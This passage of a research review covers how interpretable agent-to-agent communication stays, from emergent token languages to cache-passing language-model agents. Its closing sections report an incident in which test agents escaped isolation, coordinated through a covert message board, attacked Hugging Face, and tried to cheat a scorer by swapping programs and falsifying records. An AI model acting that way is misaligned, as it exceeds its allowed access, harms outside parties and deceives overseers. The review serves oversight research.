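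The researchers then used colours from the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages name them. The sender saw a colour, and the receiver had to tell it from one distractor. As the researchers raised the complexity weight and kept the informativeness weight fixed, the agents used fewer and fewer colour terms, merging yellow with orange for example. Their messages stayed close to the theoretical limit on how informative a code of that complexity can be. The researchers also matched each of the 110 languages with the agent whose colour terms were most similar, and they needed agents of varying complexity to find similar systems for every language. Distances between VQ-VIB tokens accounted for 97% of the variation in distances between the corresponding colours, compared with 76% for one-hot tokens.

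These results suggest that tokens can acquire human-like boundaries without labels. But the resemblance was measured using the best match from many agents, and a single training run would usually produce a weaker one. An observer would still have to work out which token stands for which colour, and the researchers didn't test whether people could. Colour is also a favourable case, because it has a coordinate system in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. Nobody has such a system for most of what a camera records, and a sender trained to help reconstruct a photograph pixel by pixel may be rewarded more for describing the wall than for describing the injured worker in front of it.

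Later work has mostly used the method for compression. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) proposes an objective that directly rewards keeping task-relevant information, which saves bandwidth but doesn't encourage a sender to convey anything else. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared VQ-VIB with other methods on three cooperative tasks. In the task that depended least on messages, VQ-VIB agents took 7.2 steps on average, while agents that didn't communicate took 6.6. In the other two, VQ-VIB agents were faster than silent ones, taking 15.9 steps instead of 19.8 in one and 18.4 instead of 38.3 in the other.

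### Training one agent at a time

Two agents that learn together can settle on any code that works. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) suspected that this freedom is one reason people can't read the resulting codes. In their experiments, a teacher network shows examples to a student network, which has to infer a concept. If both learn at once, the teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to convey "dog", and the student would learn to understand it. Milli and colleagues therefore trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, then kept it fixed while the teacher learned which examples worked best.

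The teacher's choices became much easier to follow. When the student had learned from random points inside rectangles, the teacher conveyed a rectangle by giving points near two opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. In another task, the teacher conveyed concepts such as "red" with pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border. The sensible strategy is to show two pictures that have only the concept in common. The teacher did this for 87% of concepts, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for networks that had trained together.

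The researchers also tested the examples on people. In one experiment, 60 people saw two lines from a concept with two typical lengths, then rated how likely five more lines were to belong to it. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts entirely right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples and about 3.5% expected from random ratings. Many people apparently assumed that any length between the two examples also belonged. In the task with pictures, 80 other people classified new pictures correctly 76% of the time after seeing the teacher's examples and 71% after random ones. Guessing would give 50%.

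No group saw examples from networks that had trained together, so the human tests show only that the teacher's examples beat random ones. The case for training the networks in turn therefore rests on the comparison of strategies. Training the student first and then letting both networks learn together produced a protocol no more interpretable than one from joint training throughout.

The messages in this study were examples, which resemble what they stand for, so even a random picture of a dog is evidence about dogs. Token 7 isn't evidence about anything until somebody uses it, so a designer who wanted to train a receiver on tokens first would have to supply correct uses of them. In the simulations in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), the receiver takes every message at face value, which constrains the sender much as the fixed student constrains the teacher.

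### Adding labelled examples

Lazaridou and colleagues divided the sender's training equally between the referential game and a labelling task that taught it the conventional names of objects. The agents still reached full success, after 10,000 training trials in total, and many tokens became readable because they matched those names.

*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of combining labelled examples with self-play, in which agents practise with each other for reward. It found that starting with the labelled examples was better. Much earlier work had instead let a protocol emerge first and planned to translate it later.

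For example, suppose the target language calls red, blue, green and yellow 1, 2, 3 and 4. If self-play comes first, the agents may settle on 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead. A labelled example then teaches the sender to call red 1, but the sender already calls blue 1, so two colours share a token and the agents do worse. If the labelled example comes first, self-play begins with red as 1, and the reward pushes the other colours towards the tokens still free. Lowe and colleagues observed this pattern in a game with ten tokens.

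Through self-play, agents can agree on meanings for the unlabelled tokens that differ from the intended ones. With labels for four of ten tokens, there are still $6! = 720$ ways to assign the other six, and all of them earn the same reward. Fewer labels are needed when the language is compositional. The researchers' main game had six properties with ten values each, which makes a million objects, but its target language needed only 60 tokens, and ten well-chosen examples can show them all. Starting from an emergent language still increased the number of labelled examples needed to reach 95% accuracy, by a factor of about three for agents whose initial languages had exactly the right structure but put the words in different places.

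Lowe and colleagues also tested agents in a game with photographs and English captions. The agents did much worse when trained on one block of labels and then one block of self-play than when the two alternated repeatedly. Self-play helped in the long run even though each round usually made the agents worse at English, because the next round of labels more than made up for the loss. These experiments measured how well a receiver did with an expert who used the target language, so they don't show how well people would understand the agents.

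### Aligning messages with natural language

Labels for a few tokens don't let agents communicate in ordinary sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tried to make this possible by starting with a model that already produced English. In their preferred method, this model proposed several descriptions of a picture, and the agents learned from reward which one to send. This method did better than the alternatives when people took part in the referential game. The reward was less able to change what the words meant because it only affected which of the English model's sentences the agents chose.

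Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used a language model in place of human writers. Their method, LangGround, has four steps.

1. Agents run by OpenAI's GPT-4 do the task through a text interface. The researchers record each message along with what the agent saw and did.
2. An embedding model turns each recorded message into a vector, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
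3. Small networks learn the same task by reinforcement learning. Each network sends a vector $c$ of 256 numbers, and training adds a penalty of $1 - \cos(c, c_h)$, where $c_h$ is the vector of GPT-4's message in the same situation.
4. To read a message, an observer looks up the recorded sentence whose vector is most similar.

The researchers used a game in which three agents search a small grid for prey, seeing either the neighbouring squares or only their own, and a harder task in which three specialists find and defuse bombs. The added penalty did not reduce performance. LangGround matched the best other methods in the grid game and beat them in the bomb task. Li and colleagues note that earlier attempts to add such an objective had made agents perform worse. They think theirs helped because the recordings came from agents that played well, so imitating the messages also guided the actions.

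They then replaced one of the three agents with a GPT-4 agent that had never worked with the others. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. The comparison agents in the fourth row had learned, without language data, to send messages from which their observations could be reconstructed.

| Team | Grid, neighbouring squares visible | Grid, own square only | Bomb task |
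|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two agents without language data and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

In the grid games, LangGround agents worked better with the newcomer than agents without language data did, but in the bomb task they worked worse. Each team played 24 games and results varied widely, so these three differences are each only 1 to 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. The advantage over silent agents is clearer in the last two columns. GPT-4 stood in for a human teammate throughout.

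The look-up step also loses information. The average cosine between an agent's vector and GPT-4's message was about 0.8. A vector of length 1 with that cosine has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the reference, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The receiving agents get this component and the vector's length, which the penalty ignores. An observer who looks up the nearest sentence loses the length and most of what the component contains. A translation could therefore be accurate and still omit something that the agents act on.

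In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents human-defined tokens directly. A program described each observation in a tiny language with words such as "prey" and "north", and the agents learned to produce and understand these descriptions while learning the task. Their messages averaged 1.19 tokens. In all five tasks, they did better than agents that exchanged continuous vectors, including agents trained along the lines of LangGround. In a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour, the LangGround-style agents did little better than agents that didn't communicate.

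The taught language also helped agents work with new partners. Teams of agents from separate training runs did worse than teams that had trained together, but agents with the taught language had a moderate drop and remained the most successful in every combination. To test how agents would respond to a person, the researchers inserted messages by hand. Agents told of prey to the north moved north more often, for example, although the effect of "west" was less clear because the agents already tended to go that way.

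Agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages still did better than silent agents without language training, so part of the benefit didn't come from communication. Describing the world apparently helped them represent it. The method requires more from the designer than any other in this section, since somebody has to write rules that describe every observation. Agents also can't report things their language has no words for, such as an injured worker when the vocabulary covers only prey and directions.

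### When words change their use

Agents that begin with human words may not keep the words' human meanings. This language drift happens because the reward depends on the task, and the receiver can adapt to whatever the sender does. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) shows this with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. Each agent first learned its half of the task separately, using human translations. They then trained together, and the first agent's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, so the English itself was not scored directly.

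One first agent came to use "punk" for "child". In the development data, 35 English reference sentences contained "child", and the agent wrote "punk" for 15 of them. A French caption about a child sitting on a rock became "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which the second agent translated into a perfect German sentence about a child on a rock. No training data connected "punk" with children. Presumably the first agent used the word by chance, the second learned to translate it as "Kind", and the reward then reinforced this use. Anyone who read "punk" as ordinary English would be misled, and the German output gave no sign of a problem.

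Lee and colleagues tested two constraints. A fluency reward came from a language model that scored how much each message looked like English, and a grounding reward came from a model that scored how well the message matched a photograph of the scene. The table shows BLEU scores for the intermediate English and the final German. The fluency rewards in the table come from a language model trained on photo captions.

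| What the agents trained on together | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before joint training) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward, with the first agent fixed | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and fluency | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Reward, fluency and grounding | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Training for reward alone improved the German by 8 points but worsened the English by 15. With both constraints, the English nearly recovered and the German improved further. Keeping the first agent fixed prevented drift completely, but the German then improved much less. The two constraints therefore allowed both readable messages and success in this game, but they required English text and photographs.

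A fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. A sender could convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" with the sentence "democracy is a political system", and a language model would score it as good English. Lee and colleagues made up this example, but their results support the same point. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, agents under the fluency constraint alone scored 21.6 for English, and adding photographs raised this to 23.7. The agents without photographs wrote messages that a language model scored as slightly more like English, but that were further from the correct meaning. Some of these agents still gave words new meanings, though less often. The researchers found no such cases when they used both constraints.

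Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish structural, semantic and functional drift, following Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020). In structural drift, agents drop grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when agents say "punk" for "child". In functional drift, words keep their meaning but the agents' actions no longer match them, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then carries out another. A dictionary would not help with functional drift, because every entry could be correct.

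### Keeping the words in place

Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning, a remedy that needs human data only at the start. It begins with a student model that already uses the language reasonably well. The researchers copy the student to make a teacher, train the teacher for reward, and have it produce messages for a set of situations. The student learns to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, then is copied to make the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. Because its training is short, the student tends to learn regular patterns but not the teacher's odd new usages, so the cycle removes much of the drift while keeping gains in the task.

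They tested this on objects with five properties of five values each, using a language with one word for each of the 25 values. Agents began with about 65% of the words right. Each cycle had 1,000 steps of training for reward and 400 of imitation. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both the task and fidelity to the language than training for reward alone or training that mixed reward with the original labelled examples. Both alternatives ended with higher scores for the task than for the language, which means that the receiver understood some words the sender was using wrongly. Agents that started without any language had the same vocabulary but scored close to zero for fidelity. The method also reduced drift in a French–English–German translation game like the one Lee and colleagues used.

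In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the same group (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that mixing in labelled examples works well at first but can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes agents worse at predicting real human text. Their combined method keeps the cycle of teachers and students but adds the labelled examples to the teacher's training, which reduced both problems in the translation game. The agents therefore needed human data again during training. The recent methods of Toquebiau and colleagues and Du and colleagues also keep a language objective while the agents learn the task. Today's language models face the same pressure to drift when they train for reward.

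### How much comes from discreteness?

The channel in the translation game was discrete throughout, with messages made of English words and word fragments, but their meaning still deteriorated. The score for English rose from 12.4 to 26.2 when the researchers added text and photographs without changing the channel. LangGround's channel is continuous, and it becomes more readable as language data increases. On a larger grid, Li and colleagues varied the share of situations for which they supplied GPT-4's messages. With data for all situations, the sentences an observer would look up had a BLEU score of 0.63 against GPT-4's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.50 with data for three quarters of the situations, 0.31 with half and 0.22 with a quarter.

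Du and colleagues come closest to separating the two factors. Their agents send 32 bits at each step. A small network turns those bits into a vector, and training aligns that vector with GPT-4's messages, as in LangGround. The researchers then removed one part at a time in the grid game where agents see only their own square.

| Channel | Language data | BLEU against GPT-4's messages | Steps to finish |
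|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | No | 0.04 | 10.9 |
| Continuous | Yes | 0.56 | 11.0 |
| Discrete | Yes | 0.65 | 9.1 |

Adding language data raised the discrete channel's score by 0.61, while making the channel discrete raised the score by 0.09 when language data was used. The 0.61 exaggerates the contrast, because without language data the network that turns bits into vectors had never learned to produce anything like a sentence. Its score was almost certain to be near zero, even if the bits themselves had been easy to decode. The 0.09 is uncertain too, because the continuous channel was also trained without the objective that made messages useful for reconstructing observations. Both figures come from comparing messages with GPT-4's wording, not from testing human readers.

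Another measurement in the paper avoids the first problem because it doesn't involve sentences. Without language data, topographic similarity between messages and the agents' positions was 0.37 for a discrete method and 0.54 for a continuous one. With language data, it was 0.73 for the paper's own discrete method and 0.67 for LangGround, which is continuous. The methods with language data scored higher on both types of channel, while the discrete method scored lower than the continuous one without language data and slightly higher with it, though the four methods also differ in other ways.

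A discrete channel can still limit how much information passes between the agents unread, which language data can't do. In LangGround, the observer reads a sentence while the receiver acts on 256 numbers. Discrete messages can also carry information the observer doesn't see if there are too many possible messages. Du and colleagues' messages can carry 32 bits, but their phrase list for this game came from 1,362 recorded situations, so looking up a phrase gives an observer at most 10.4 bits. Up to 21.6 bits per message could reach the receiver without appearing in the translation. If the agents could send only the number of a phrase on the list, the observer and the receiver would get the same message, and training would then have to keep the meanings of the phrases from drifting.

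## Language-model agents that exchange text or vectors

Agents built on large language models usually communicate in text, a discrete channel with a very large vocabulary. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, for example, choose each token from about 152,000 words and word fragments. One token can therefore carry up to 17.2 bits, and a message of 128 tokens up to about 2,200 bits. No observer could list the possible messages in advance or learn what each one means by watching the agents. People can read the messages anyway, because the models learned the tokens from human writing and mostly use them as people do.

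Unlike the text that language models exchange, the tokens of a small invented vocabulary have no meanings that an observer already knows. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained two agents that began without any language and had seven tokens. Each agent saw only its own private state but needed to know its partner's. To find out what the tokens meant, the researchers had to measure the information in them, train probes and disable parts of the system. They concluded that the messages were mainly about the sender's own state. They deliberately avoided language models, which may write "I" simply because people do. Such inherited meanings would have spoiled their study of how self-reference arises, but an overseer depends on them to read agents' messages.

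These two kinds of agent differ in much more than vocabulary, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of human meanings. The flag experiment of Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues comes closer, because GPT-4o wrote both the English and the covert messages, choosing from the same tokens. People understood the covert messages far less often, mainly because the words no longer had their usual meanings. For these readers, human meanings mattered more than vocabulary size.

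### Passing a cache instead of a message

Text is a slow way for models to communicate. To produce each token, a language model computes a long vector called a hidden state, turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and picks one. A model reading the text receives only the token, not the vector. The model producing the text also keeps a cache, which it uses to produce each new token. The cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every position in the text at every layer of the network. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which one model passes its cache to another instead of sending text.

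Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do this with copies of a single model in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. In one version of their LatentMAS system, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its hidden state back in as the next input. A fixed matrix first converts the hidden state into the form the model expects of an input. The planner repeats this step up to 80 times, and each repetition adds to the cache.
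3. The system places the planner's cache in front of the critic's, so the critic can consult it as if it had done the planner's work itself.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn. Only the solver writes anything.

The method needs no training, but it requires models whose layers have the same shape. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models by training a small network called a fuser, leaving the language models unchanged. Both models read the question. The fuser then takes their two caches, layer by layer, and computes what to add to the receiving model's cache. The receiving model answers from the combined cache, and the other model writes no text.

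Vectors could carry far more than text. Zou and colleagues assume that a hidden state is a combination of independent directions, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1. Their largest model has 5,120 such directions, so a hidden state has $3^{5120}$ possible values and could carry

$$5120 \times \log_2 3 \approx 8{,}115 \text{ bits},$$

as much as 471 text tokens. The calculation gives a capacity under a strong assumption. The agents may convey much less.

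### Where the gains come from

LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the same agents communicating in text, and Cache-to-Cache was about 2.5 times as fast as text overall. In one of Fu and colleagues' Cache-to-Cache tests, the first model took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens of advice, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

The gains in accuracy are smaller. Zou and colleagues report average improvements over text of 2.8% when the agents work in sequence and 4.6% when three specialists report to a summarizer. The individual results for the Qwen3 models imply smaller gains, about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. LatentMAS did better than text in 35 of those 48 comparisons, equally well in 5 and worse in 8. Some differences rest on very few questions. For instance, a lead of 3.4 points on a mathematics competition with 30 problems is a difference of one problem.

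The researchers also replaced one part of LatentMAS at a time with text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a medium-sized Qwen3 model, alongside the result for agents that used text throughout.

| How agents reason | What they pass on | School mathematics | Short programs | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In text | Full text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| In vectors | Last 128 tokens of text | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
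| In text | Cache | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| In vectors | Cache | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

With a text channel, the agents in the second row scored up to nine points lower, but they could pass on only 128 tokens. Agents that reasoned in text and passed on all of it did better in every column. They did slightly worse when they passed on caches instead of the full text, so the advantage of LatentMAS can't come from the channel alone. On the medical questions, keeping everything in text would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and made the system much slower.

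Fu and colleagues' results need similar care. Their receiving model was the smallest Qwen3, and the other was a Qwen2.5 of about the same size. Their scores, averaged over four multiple-choice tests, are as follows.

| What the receiving model gets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| Nothing, but with extra training | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model | 42.6% |
| Fused cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
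| Fused cache from the other model | 48.0% |

The fused cache beat text by 5.4 points, but 3.8 of those points remained when the receiving model was connected only to a copy of itself, which had no additional knowledge. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the trained fuser, which had no equivalent in the text exchange. The experiment shows that cache exchange can be useful, but the 5.4-point gap does not measure how much information is lost by using words.

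All these models were small even by 2025 standards, so the results don't show how much today's strongest models would gain. If larger models gain as much speed, developers will have a commercial reason to stop using text between agents, whatever happens to accuracy.

### Can people read the exchange?

Fu and colleagues judge their method by accuracy and speed. They mention that models could exchange caches without explicit text, and say this might benefit privacy by exposing less content. It would also keep an overseer from seeing that content.

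Zou and colleagues looked for a way to follow what their agents were doing. In a "debug mode", each agent still passes on its cache but also writes a text answer from the same starting point, including any caches it has received. The next agent never sees this text. The researchers checked the intermediate text by hand for 100 school mathematics problems, 80 of which the system had solved. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 solved problems and wrong for 18 of the 20 others. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe.

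The text shows what an agent would have written, which may differ from what it passed on. The text and the final answer could also agree simply because some questions are harder than others. In one problem, a doll "costs as much as 3 action figures and one red car costs 4 dollars". In debug mode, the refiner wrote that the doll costs as much as three action figures plus a car. The solver made the same mistake and gave a total of 54 dollars instead of 50. The refiner's cache may have passed the mistake on, but the solver also saw the question, and the wording is easy to misread in this way.

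Researchers could separate these explanations by running the solver several times on each question with different caches from the refiner. If the refiner's text reflects its cache, the solver should make the mistake more often on the same question when the text contains it. Researchers could also swap the caches of two runs and see whether the mistake moves with the cache. They could then ask separate groups of people to predict the solver's answer from the question alone, from the debug text, or from the messages of agents that communicate in writing. The group with only the question is essential because people can often guess where a problem will go wrong.

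An observer can also use an easier method, which is to print the most likely word for each LatentMAS vector. LatentMAS itself skips the step that turns a hidden state into a word, but the observer can perform it on a copy. Zou and colleagues found that the vectors lie in much the same region as those of ordinary text, so some of these words may make sense. However, a single word conveys at most 17.2 bits, while the receiving agent acts on the whole cache. Looking up the nearest sentence in LangGround has the same limitation.

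### Would a learned codebook help?

A designer could put a learned codebook between the models that replaces each vector they exchange with the nearest of, say, 4,096 entries. An observer could then log and count the entries, and each would carry at most 12 bits, less than a word in Qwen3's vocabulary. But the entries would have no human meanings attached, so the observer would need to build and test a dictionary, as with the small agents in earlier experiments. Liu's *AI Mother Tongue* shows that a codebook guarantees little, since its only reliable distinction was a rule the designer had written in.

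Text works much like a codebook. The sending model chooses an entry from a fixed list, and the receiving model looks up a learned vector for it. In this respect, words are prototype tokens, and those with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Replacing words with a smaller learned list would make the messages easier to tabulate but probably harder to read. Neither LatentMAS nor Cache-to-Cache uses such a list, so we can't tell from their results how much it would reduce accuracy.

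### Reading the messages of real agents

An incident in July 2026 showed what people can learn from text that agents write only for each other. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered they could create folders in a shared software store and read each other's folder names. About 1,200 agents used this as a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and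 reasoning.

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Most of it is English, but understanding it takes background knowledge that an overseer doesn't share with the agents. The sender's task was to exploit a flaw labelled ARV010841, but the program never used, or "consumed", the output of the faulty code, so the sender was asking for ideas. METR observes that other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

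The board was comparatively easy to inspect because messages began with markers such as "zzASK" and "zzHOLD", so the investigators could sort about 93% of the 1.2 million entries with simple search patterns. They found 19,327 questions and requests and 37,597 entries that shared information or ideas. About 87% of all entries were fragments of files, mostly compressed archives, so most of what the board carried wasn't prose that a person could simply read. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but examined far fewer.

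The investigators could also interpret much of what the messages meant. METR worked out that the agents were trying to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer by replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the records of their own actions, or interfering with the scoring. Most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. The investigators could also see how assignments passed between agents. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

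In some cases, a reader could correctly predict what the receiver would do from the plain meaning of a message. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account and asked the board to consent to or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it, and the first wrote in its reasoning that it should not send the email.

The investigators depended heavily on records other than the messages. At first they weren't sure that a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, because anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. With a nearly complete set of agent records, METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for 6 more. Someone with only the board could have read the messages but often couldn't have told who sent them or why.

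### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Human words can also mislead a reader. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after the first, they learned that it was an agent's name, taken from the program it had to attack. With an arbitrary token such as "token 31", they would at least have realized that they didn't know what it meant.

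The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent had seen its flag without using the specified flaw and believed that the scorer would disqualify it for that. A "causal" scorer checked how an agent had obtained the flag. These meanings developed within days through the agents' messages, without the long training that changed the meaning of "punk" in Lee and colleagues' translation game. METR could explain them from the agents' reasoning and actions, but it never discovered what one agent meant by asking others to "bind" a "forge" or "eval expected leak".

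The volume of text also made the messages hard to review. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At one minute each, one person would need 1,050 hours to read them, and the agents' own records were far longer. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages of reports and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One report covered an episode in which an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a diagnostic test, but it didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. An AI classifier also couldn't reliably tell messages about falsifying records from messages about tricking the scorer, so METR merged the two categories.

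Readable text can also carry content that its readers don't notice. METR began its work more than two weeks after the attack had ended, so its success shows what people can reconstruct afterwards. Preventing such an attack would require a person or a reliable system to understand the messages as the agents send them.

The investigation shows that, in a single case, people with full records and plenty of help from AI could understand much of what the agents wrote. It can't show how much harder this would have been with caches or learned codes, because METR had no comparison group of agents that used them. Some of the evidence, such as the commands the agents ran, would have been available whatever channel they used.

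### Does written reasoning stay readable?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. METR had access to this raw text and needed it to understand the messages. The reasoning was abbreviated but often clear. An agent deciding whether to give up its own task for an experiment that would help the others wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other passages were harder to follow. When METR paraphrased passages for publication, it marked the parts whose meaning it was unsure of, and it left one passage out because a paraphrase would have suggested too much certainty.

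Reasoning can be readable without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what leads the model to act. In this incident, the agents' written reasoning often matched their actions. Agents wrote that they intended to cheat and then tried to. Some wrote that they had falsified the output of a command, and METR found such falsified outputs in about 7% of the records. The reasoning helped the investigators recognise that these outputs were false. METR also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

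It is much harder to draw conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out. METR found only a few weak signs that agents wanted to avoid being detected by people. It also found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did. If the reasoning is faithful, the agents rarely thought about avoiding detection or alerting a human, but if it isn't, they may have had motives they never wrote down. Researchers can test whether the reasoning is faithful by editing a piece of it, letting the model continue, and checking whether its action changes, but METR's investigation didn't include such a test.

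Training could make written reasoning less useful in two ways. Rewarding only the final result doesn't encourage the model to keep its reasoning understandable to people, so its use of words can drift, as it did between small agents. If a developer penalizes reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself, and METR suggests this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning.

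METR's records can't show whether training made the reasoning harder to read, because nearly all of them come from two models in a single week. To find out, researchers would need samples of a model's reasoning from several stages of training. They could ask people to read the samples from each stage and explain what the model was about to do and why. The researchers could then edit the reasoning to see whether the model's action changes.

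That kind of study would be impossible for most agents in systems such as LatentMAS, because only the last agent writes anything. The message board was hard to interpret even with access to the agents' reasoning. If the agents had reasoned and communicated in vectors, METR would have had their commands and the results, but no written account of what they were trying to do.
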